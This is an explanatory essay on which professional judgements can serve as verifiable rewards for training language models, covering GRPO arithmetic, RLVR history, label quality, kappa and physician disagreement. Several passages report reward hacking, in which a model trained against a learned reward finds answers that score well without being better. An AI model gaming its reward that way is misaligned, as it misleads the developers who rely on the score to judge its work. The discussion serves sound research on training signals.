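# Which human judgements can be turned into verifiable training signals for AI systems

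## How AI systems are trained on checkable answers

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one of them. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but doesn't make it good at answering questions, so developers then train it further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and each answer receives a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

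A verifiable reward comes from checking a model's answer against something fixed independently of the model, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or an event in the world. The verifier is whatever does the checking. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) now underpins most open reasoning models. Its best-known successes are in mathematics and programming, where answer keys and tests are plentiful, whereas physicians and lawyers seldom have either.

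### From a score to a changed model

The textbook account by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the training to a short cycle that runs again and again over the same questions. For a single question it goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. They differ, because it draws its tokens at random.
2. The verifier scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the other scores in the group.
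4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its probabilities, so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less.

The third step is there because a raw score carries little information. A reward of 1 on a question the model always gets right is no news. An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), supplies the comparison by training a second model, about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each answer receives an "advantage":

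A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the group's mean reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean.

One question in Lambert's book is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. If the policy writes four answers and only one ends in 77, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from that mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433.

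| Final answer | What went wrong | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | nothing | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 78 | counted 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 75 | left out 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 86 | counted 9 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first answer, the only right one, more likely with a weight of 1.73, and makes each of the other three less likely with a weight of 0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have a weight of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result moves the model more in both cases.

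If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can therefore help with a question only if the model already gets it right some of the time. Lambert describes the effect similarly, saying that behaviour that worked occasionally in the original model becomes dependable. Groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong are common, according to Gupta and Joshi. One later variant of the algorithm discards them, and another leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

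In its basic form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer. If a solution reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out, the errors therefore receive the same +1.73 as the correct steps. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an answer, and it subtracts a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. Without limits like these, a model can get better at the training questions but worse at other tasks.

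### Where the teaching signal comes from

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of further training, uses no reward. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. For the question about primes, somebody has to write out a worked solution, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the final answer, 77. Supervised fine-tuning is efficient and teaches a format or manner well, but the results depend on the quality of the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model, finds that human-written examples tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

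Many requests have no single correct answer to check against. Lambert gives the example of explaining opportunity cost, where one explanation can be clearer or more complete than another but no answer key lists the correct one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to such requests, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer. That model's score becomes the reward. This works for almost anything people can compare. But because the reward is a prediction of approval, an AI system trained against it for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the reward was meant to measure.

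For general requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which an earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, had compared. The company used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with a check. For a mathematics problem, a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the submitted program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that such a check costs almost nothing to run, returns the same score every time, and is hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. This condition is demanding,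 but it comes close to holding in a mathematics contest, where examiners want the final number. Even there, verifiers make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" because the key has "1/2". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the designer must still choose what to reward and by how much. DeepSeek, for instance, added a bonus for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance in return for answers people could read.

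These methods are more alike than their names suggest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes preference rewards and verifiable rewards in a single formal framework and concludes that they differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm. GRPO's history supports this, since DeepSeek first ran it with a learned reward model and only later with rules. The arithmetic in the table above would be the same for a legal opinion or a prognosis, so applying the method to a new profession mostly means finding a trustworthy source for the column of rewards.

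### How checkable answers became central

Rewarding a system for right answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried versions of it on language models since 2022. In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained with PPO, and their verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could test.

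The gains were modest. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the check, the results were noisier and the mathematics scores lower. They also saw the drift problem, with the policy's average score usually falling as it moved further from its starting point.

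The team had planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, where ground truth means the fact that would settle whether an answer was right. Lambert explains that they changed the name because a checking function does not need a single correct answer on file. For example, thousands of different programs may pass the same tests. This matters for professional work, which often has more than one acceptable answer.

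OpenAI had released o1, a model that relied on this kind of training, two months before Tülu 3, but DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, showed publicly what the method could do at scale. An experimental version, R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a rule-based verifier rewarded correct results and a prescribed layout. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which produced more than five million scored answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest in which every answer is a number, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began re-examining its own steps without having been trained on examples of this. The developers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they were concerned about reward hacking.

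The same report describes an intermediate stage in building R1, in which DeepSeek took a model that had been through a little supervised fine-tuning and trained it with reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Its score on the mathematics examination rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of everyday requests, in which a language model judges the answers in place of human readers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2, so training on checkable problems had done little for everyday requests overall. Both scores rose steeply in the final stage, which added preference rewards. However, the reward model had learned from comparisons made in the format of one of the two tests, so some of that rise may reflect fitting to the test.

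Training on checkable answers began with mathematics and code partly because examiners and programmers had already been writing answer keys and tests for decades for their own purposes. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, and adds that effort spent beforehand can widen the gap. An answer key makes it trivial to check a contest solution that would be laborious to check from scratch, and good tests can check code in seconds, without the tedium of reading it.

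The essay names five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, each answer can be checked in seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the answer's real quality, and answers can be ranked by degree instead of only passing or failing. Its counterexample is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Speed matters even in programming. DeepSeek held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor on those tasks.

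The essay concludes from this that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which it calls the "verifier's law". Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the opening of a reference book on the method, takes much the same view and gives writing as an example of something extremely hard to verify. The claim fits the record well as a rule of thumb, but the evidence for it as a law is weaker. The main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, and the essay itself concedes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. Success on tasks chosen for being checkable cannot show how steeply performance falls as checking gets harder.

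### One physician, one patient, four judgements

A physician treating a 74-year-old who came into hospital short of breath has to make four judgements before the patient goes home. The physician has to name the disease, predict whether the patient will be back in hospital within thirty days, choose a treatment, and decide whether its likely benefits are worth the side effects, extra tablets and regular trips to a clinic.

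A language model can write sixteen different answers to each of these. Supervised fine-tuning could teach it to write what physicians have written in such cases, and preference training could teach it to write what physicians or patients like to read. Either might be useful, but either would also pass on the writers' or readers' mistakes. Training the model to be right about this patient requires a reward for each of the sixteen answers. GRPO will update the model from any sixteen rewards that are not all equal, even if they have nothing to do with the patient.

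Training a model on each of the four judgements would require something to check its answers against, as 77 was for the sum of the primes. Someone would have to record it, it would have to arrive soon enough to be useful, and it would have to be right often enough that a model could learn from it millions of times without learning the mistakes. If no such check exists for one of the four, would anything weaker still be worth training on?

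## Deciding whether a judgement can be checked

The four judgements about the breathless patient differ in what would settle them. The disease is an existing fact, because something is already wrong with the heart or the lungs whether or not anyone identifies it. Readmission within thirty days is a future event. Which treatment is best depends on a counterfactual, because answering it means comparing what happened under the treatment the patient had with what would have happened under the others. Whether the benefits are worth the tablets and the clinic visits is a valuation, and two patients with the same illness and the same prospects could reasonably disagree about it.

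Lenders face the same mixture of questions. They ask whether a firm's accounts are accurate, whether the firm will default, whether it would have done better on easier terms, and whether the interest is worth the risk. Everyday wording tends to blur these. "Is this a good loan?" could mean any of the last three, so someone has to restate the question until it is clear what would settle it.

Judgements about existing facts and future events are the promising kinds, but many still make poor training material. Six questions help to screen a judgement. Their order matters because an early "no" usually makes the later questions pointless.

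1. Is there a fact that settles the judgement?
2. Does the fact become known in time?
3. Does someone record it independently of the judgement?
4. Are there enough like cases?
5. Is the domain regular enough to learn?
6. Can the learner make many attempts cheaply?

Psychologists worked out much of this list decades ago, while trying to decide which human experts deserve trust.

### What makes human experts good

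Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why decision researchers kept finding that experts made flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists found experts better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau proposed that the decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while the cognitive scientists had studied people in static domains, such as physicists. Competence depends on knowledge, temperament, skill and strategy, and also on having a suitable task.

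Shanteau's review found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Psychiatrists are unlikely to be less able than grain inspectors, so the work itself probably accounts for much of the difference.

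Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career showing that intuitive judgement is often wrong, and Klein had spent his studying fire commanders and others whose intuition is often right, so they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their account, skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some detect dangerous infections before the blood tests turn positive. People who pick shares lack valid cues, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe Kahneman and Klein's position as the consensus since the 1990s.

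The task can matter more than the person doing it. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) examined forecasts of temperature and rainfall and found that they were highly accurate and differed far more between the two tasks than between forecasters. Screening should therefore apply to tasks rather than whole professions. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. Auditors may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable (the money customers owe) but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting routine rain than hail.

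These findings about people apply only partly to AI systems, because software is more consistent than people, which helps a great deal when cues are weak. In a study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein recount, 29 clinicians read the personality test profiles of 861 patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that mechanical prediction beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8.

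So a profession's poor performance does not show that AI cannot learn its work. Its members may do badly because their domain is irregular, or because nobody tells them how their cases turned out. Better records would help only in the second case.

### A fact that someone records

Economists distinguish between verifiable and unverifiable information. *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that you can insure yourself against rain tomorrow, because a court can establish whether it rained, but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can't establish that even though you will know. This suggests a rough test for a training signal: whether two people who distrust each other could write an enforceable bet on the answer. If they could, someone can probably produce a label, which is a recorded answer used as a proxy for the truth.

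Valuations fail this test. The usual substitute is agreement among experts, which can be recorded. But it shows only what the experts think, and it is sometimes unstable. According to the introduction to the second edition of the *Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, expert auditors' assessments have differed more from one another than those of less experienced auditors.

Late feedback is less of an obstacle for software than for people. Kahneman and Klein observe that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgements. A lender may wait five years to learn whether a loan was sound, but a model can train today on loans from ten years ago. Such training depends on old cases still resembling new ones, so slow outcomes can be usable in a stable domain but may arrive too late to be useful in a fast-changing one.

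It is easier to overlook whether the outcome is independent of the judgement. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because the physician's unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. The outcomes were real, prompt and carefully noted, but a model trained to agree with the physician on these records would have scored almost perfectly while learning nothing about early typhoid.

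Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind when the cases people learn from match the cases they will later face, apart from random error, and wicked when the two differ systematically. Their main example is a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates and watches how the recruits perform. The manager never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, a problem known as selective labels. If excellent mentors also improve the recruits' performance, the test looks better than it is. If the local university then lowers its admission standards, the strongest candidates stop appearing, and the manager's past experience no longer matches the people who apply.

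Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help, because these mismatches, unlike random error, do not average out as cases accumulate. A company with a million personnel files may only have a more precise estimate of the wrong relationship. This is why the question about independent records comes before the question about volume.

### How many cases are enough

To check whether a newly trained forecaster is better than the old one, a developer can have both give probabilities for the same events. The squared error of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each event, the developer subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's, then averages the differences.

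An average difference of 0.01 would be worth having. It is what a forecaster loses, on average, by stating probabilities ten percentage points away from the true chances, since 0.1² = 0.01. Individual differences vary much more than that, because luck favours first one forecaster and then the other. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the average over n independent events has a standard error of 0.15/√n. By the usual convention, a difference counts as detected when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck alone about one time in twenty. Setting 0.01 equal to 1.96 standard errors gives:

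n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 864

Detecting a difference of 0.01 therefore takes a minimum of about 860 resolved cases. With that many, a forecaster who really is better by 0.01 would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured difference falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, 2.80 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and the number of cases rises to about 1,760. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases.

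A weather office that makes one rain forecast a day collects 860 cases in about two years and four months. Thirty stations would collect that many within a month, but one storm can wet many stations at once, so their forecasts would count for less than 860 independent cases. A board that decides one merger a year would need 860 years. Pooling the records of a hundred boards cuts this to under nine years, but only if the mergers are similar enough to treat as the same kind of case, and a bank's purchase of a rival may reveal little about a drug company's purchase of a laboratory.

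These cases are only for testing, and the developer needs separate ones for training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained on about 333,000 questions, counting any repeats. Specialising an already capable model might take far fewer, but a few dozen mergers would still be very few to learn from.

Jason Wei describes an exception in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Google's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions by repeated guessing and checking, and one of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. The system does not need to generalise to other cases here, because the goal is a better answer to this one problem. This works when a program can check each guess immediately. A board cannot check a proposed merger this way, because the evidence arrives only after the deal.

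### Chance and regularity

Having many labels doesn't help if nothing predicts them. Share prices supply many prompt, independent outcomes, yet Kahneman and Klein say that people who predict individual shares work in a "zero-validity environment", at least to a good approximation. They say the same of long-term political forecasts, citing Tetlock's finding that experienced experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Such political forecasts come close to what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody can measure the chances from similar cases.

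A domain can be regular even when chance affects many of its outcomes. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play wins more over time, so players can improve with practice. In a domain with no regularity, GRPO would still update the model, making whatever the lucky answers contained more likely. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem in people who succeed by luck and come to believe they are skilled.

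An easy precaution is to fit a simple statistical model to some of the old cases and see whether it predicts the rest better than the average rate does. If it does, the outcomes are at least partly predictable. If it doesn't, they may still be, since a language model can read notes and letters that a simple model ignores. In the 1997 weather study, human forecasters did about as well as a linear regression, one of the simplest such models, and the task's predictability was an excellent guide to their accuracy.

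### Why cheap repetition matters

Wei equates being able to check solutions with being able to build a training environment, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed that equivalence in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Patel was puzzled by computer use, in which AI operates websites and applications as a person would. It is easy to check whether the AI ordered the right item, yet progress had been much slower than in coding.

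Patel's explanation is that a domain also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel, in a simulator that behaves identically each time. In coding, a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same unfinished program, but if they practised on Amazon's checkout page, Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular applications for agents to practise on. This took a lot of labour in June, but Patel expected it to get easier as AI systems became good enough to build the replicas themselves. Patel also mentions other likely causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so computer use is only suggestive evidence for the argument.

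The implications are more serious for tasks that nobody can replicate, such as Patel's examples of building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it.

These examples are all actions, but the forecasts that go with them are much easier to repeat. Winning a case requires a court, whereas a forecast of the ruling can be made from the case file and scored when the ruling is known. Once a lender knows that a firm defaulted, it can score thousands of forecasts against that outcome, because a forecast made after the event cannot affect it. Patel's argument therefore applies strongly to counterfactuals and to skills that consist of acting, and much less to diagnosis and forecasting from stored records. Thousands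 of forecasts about one merger still share a single outcome, however, so they cannot replace forecasts about many different mergers.

Patel has since become more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI will speed up AI research. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity at work. If future systems learn from far fewer examples, as people do, it would matter less whether a judgement can be repeated easily and in large numbers. But a judgement would still be impossible to check if there were no fact to check it against or if nobody had kept the necessary record.

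### Taking composite judgements apart

Most professional questions combine several kinds of judgement, and it often helps to separate them. A board considering a merger wants to know whether the target has hidden debts (an existing fact), whether regulators will approve the deal (a future event), whether the company would do better without it (a counterfactual) and how much risk the shareholders should bear (a value judgement). A model could train on the first two, using records from many companies, even though no one can score the decision as a whole.

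Decision theory offers a systematic way to make the split. The value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its worth:

value of option a = Σ P(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

Observed outcomes can test the probabilities for the option someone chose. The probabilities for the rejected options are counterfactual, although experiments that assign options at random can test them on average. The worths V are valuations, so they can't be checked against outcomes.

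Suppose a drug lowers the 74-year-old patient's chance of readmission from 25% to 20% but brings a 3% chance of serious bleeding. The drug is better than no treatment by 5 − 3 = 2 points if the patient thinks a bleed is as bad as a readmission, but worse by 6 − 5 = 1 point if the patient thinks a bleed is twice as bad. Both choices are sensible and based on the same probabilities. A model could learn to estimate these probabilities, but a reward for choosing "correctly" between treatment and no treatment would build in somebody's view of how bad a bleed is.

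A judgement split into checkable parts may still take a long time to check. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Skill at one part also may not extend to related parts. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts who can judge whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Developers therefore have to test whether a model trained on the checkable parts also improves on the others.

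### Twelve judgements screened

The entries below are rough and can vary with local circumstances. For example, a hospital that runs a confirming test on every patient has better labels for diagnosis than one that relies on the first physician's notes. "Stored files" means that a model can make many attempts at old cases whose outcomes are known.

| Judgement | Kind | Known in time? | Independent record? | Enough like cases? | Regular enough? | Cheap to repeat? | Prospects for training |
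|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain here tomorrow? | Future event | Next day | Yes, a rain gauge | Yes | Yes | Yes, stored files | Good |
| Which disease does this patient have? | Existing fact | Often within days | Sometimes; later notes may copy the first diagnosis | Yes, for common diseases | Fairly | Yes, stored files | Good where a separate test settles it |
| Will the patient be back in hospital within thirty days? | Future event | Thirty days | Yes, unless staff act on the forecast | Yes | Partly | Yes, stored files | Fair |
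| Which treatment is best for this patient? | Counterfactual | Never for one patient | Only for the treatment given | Yes, for common diseases | Partly | No | Averages only, from randomised trials |
| Are the benefits worth the side effects? | Valuation | No settling fact | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | None from outcomes |
| Do customers owe what the accounts show? | Existing fact | Weeks | Yes, customers' own records | Yes | Yes | Yes, stored files | Good |
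| Is the management committing fraud? | Existing fact | Years, if ever | Only for frauds that come to light | Few | Doubtful | Yes, stored files | Poor |
| Will this borrower default? | Future event | Months to years | Only for loans granted | Yes | Weakly, but enough to help | Yes, stored files | Fair to good |
| Will this share beat the market next year? | Future event | One year | Yes, the market price | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes, stored files | Poor |
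| Will the court rule for the client? | Future event | Months to years | Yes, unless the parties settle | Yes, for common claims | Varies by type of case | Forecasts yes, advocacy no | Fair for forecasts |
| Would this experiment give the same result again? | Future event | Months to years | Only if someone repeats it | Few | Unclear | Yes, stored files | Limited by the number of repeats |
| Would the company be better off with this merger? | Counterfactual | Never | No | No | Doubtful | No | Only for its checkable parts |

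## Choosing the label and measuring how far to trust it

Once a judgement has passed the screening questions, a developer needs a recorded answer to train against, and often there are several. Say the physician thinks the 74-year-old has heart failure. The developer could compare that diagnosis with a heart ultrasound, the code on the hospital's bill, the votes of three cardiologists who read the file later, or the note another physician wrote that evening. These will differ for some patients, and the model will learn whichever one the developer picks.

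The table ranks the common sources, starting with those that depend least on anyone's opinion of the case.

| Source of the label | What it really records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A later event, such as readmission | That something happened where somebody was keeping count | A patient who dies at home on day ten counts as "not readmitted" |
| A definitive test, such as a biopsy | What a specialist found in one sample | The needle can miss the tumour, and the specialist can misread the slide |
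| An official record, such as a billing code | What an institution wrote down for its own purposes | Staff may choose the code that gets the bill paid |
| An expert panel | What most members thought, given the same file | Members can share a mistake |
| A single expert | One person's standard on one day | Nobody can tell the standard from the quirks |

The order is only a default. For judging whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, three radiologists' readings are a better label than whether the patient died that month, because age, treatment and luck also affect who dies. Tests described as "definitive" can also involve a good deal of opinion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached only 75.3% concordance, and 48% on borderline samples.

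### Labels copied from records

Official records are popular because they are cheap and plentiful. Two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, hold about 600,000 images in total. Labelling that many by hand would have taken radiologists years, so a program extracted the findings from the written report that came with each X-ray. Programs of this kind have trouble with negation. In one case, the program labelled an image as pneumonia even though the report said there was "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

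Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists check the labels on 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The two radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the rejection in 64 of them. Most of these errors therefore seem to have arisen when the program turned the reports' sentences into labels.

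These percentages do not apply to the whole collections, because the sample gave rare and difficult findings as much weight as common ones. Rafferty and Rajan treated the program's "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, and agreement in that category was among the lowest, between 15% and 40%. A lesion can be many things besides cancer, so some of those errors may come from the relabelling. The two radiologists disagreed about whether the label was right on about a fifth of the images, so neither is a perfect standard.

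### Agreement beyond chance

How often two readers agree overstates their reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. If each reader called 10% of X-rays positive at random, both would say "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images and "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% of images without looking at any.

Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

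κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two readers agree on 90% of images, then:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A count of 100 such images makes it clear why 90% is less impressive than it sounds.

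| | Second reader: positive | Second reader: negative |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: positive | 5 | 5 |
| First reader: negative | 5 | 85 |

Of the 15 images that at least one reader calls positive, both readers call only 5 positive. If each reader had called half the images positive, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappas from places with very different disease rates are therefore hard to compare.

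Some common diagnoses score poorly on this measure. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which major depression had a kappa of 0.28, even though the clinicians used structured criteria. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that developers should publish a figure like kappa with any set of medical labels, because a model's score is hard to interpret without it. A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, since two people who learned the same bad habit at the same hospital will also agree very well.

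### Why physicians disagree

HealthBench is a large test of how well AI systems answer health questions. In one part, physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. About 77% of their verdicts were passes, so chance agreement would be about 65%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.37.

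A few harsh graders or badly worded criteria seem to explain only part of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts among its possible sources. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement, because the model had no separate term for those differences.

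The most useful finding in practice is that disagreement depended on the kind of uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by whether they were uncertain and why. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. They disagreed on 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer, about the same as with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians find it easy to agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

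This suggests that adding missing facts to the case files would help more than looking for better graders, though it might not help much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The data are also limited because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders each, so most disagreements were one against one, with no majority to learn from. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show how often physicians would have contradicted themselves. It may have been often, since in another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

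### The ceiling that labels set

If a panel is right about 90% of cases, an expert who is right about every case will score only 90% against it, because the panel's mistakes will look like the expert's.

On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 95% against the same panel disagrees with it on 5 cases in every 100. The panel is wrong on 10, so the model must have repeated at least 5 of the panel's errors, and its true accuracy is between 85% and 95%. A model that scores 90% could have a true accuracy between 80% and 100%, so it could be perfect despite its lower score. A score above the panel's own accuracy suggests that the model learned the panel's errors along with its knowledge, unless the test is small. With 100 cases, a perfect expert's score would typically vary by about three points either way, depending on how many of the panel's errors are in the test.

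Usually nobody knows how often the panel is right, but its votes can be used to estimate how often another expert would agree with the majority. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that if four out of five experts support an answer, another expert with similar training has an 80% chance of giving it too. An expert's expected score against the majority answers is then the share of votes behind those answers. If the experts split three to two on each of 100 cases, another expert would have about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. If nine out of ten supported every majority answer, the chance would be 99%.

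Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 CheXpert X-rays that five radiologists, rather than a program, had labelled. Three other radiologists read the same images. Their accuracy averaged 95% where the five had been unanimous and 63% where the five had split three to two, close to what the formula predicts.

Differences in skill are also harder to see in disputed cases. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On the 345 images where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists were right 98% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 72%. On the 50 images where the panel split three to two, the scores were 67% and 60%. Newer models may well do better, but disputed labels could obscure a difference in skill in any comparison that relies on them. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, which requires several opinions on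 every case.

Their formula describes an expert drawn from the same pool as the panel, and software can sometimes outperform such an expert. They mention a study in which models scored 67% on a task where people scored 57%, and find a gap of that size unsurprising given chance variation. Models could also score higher because they are more consistent. A model trained on many experts' votes may learn which way most of them lean and so predict the majority better than any one of them can, much as Goldberg's statistical models outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

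### Combining several opinions

Gitau's example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow are plasma cells of a certain kind, and experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. If one specialist labels all the cells, the model learns that specialist's version of the standard. A majority vote reduces the effect of individual habits, but the resulting labels no longer show which cells were borderline.

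Voting can improve accuracy a good deal. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Adjudication, in which a third reader decides only when the first two disagree, gives the same result as a majority vote of three for less work. On a yes-or-no question the first two disagree 18% of the time, so each case takes an average of 2.18 readings instead of 3. Both methods rely on readers making independent mistakes. If a tumour doesn't show on the film, all three readers will miss it. An adjudicator who has seen the first two opinions may not be independent either. Elangovan and colleagues advise treating the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

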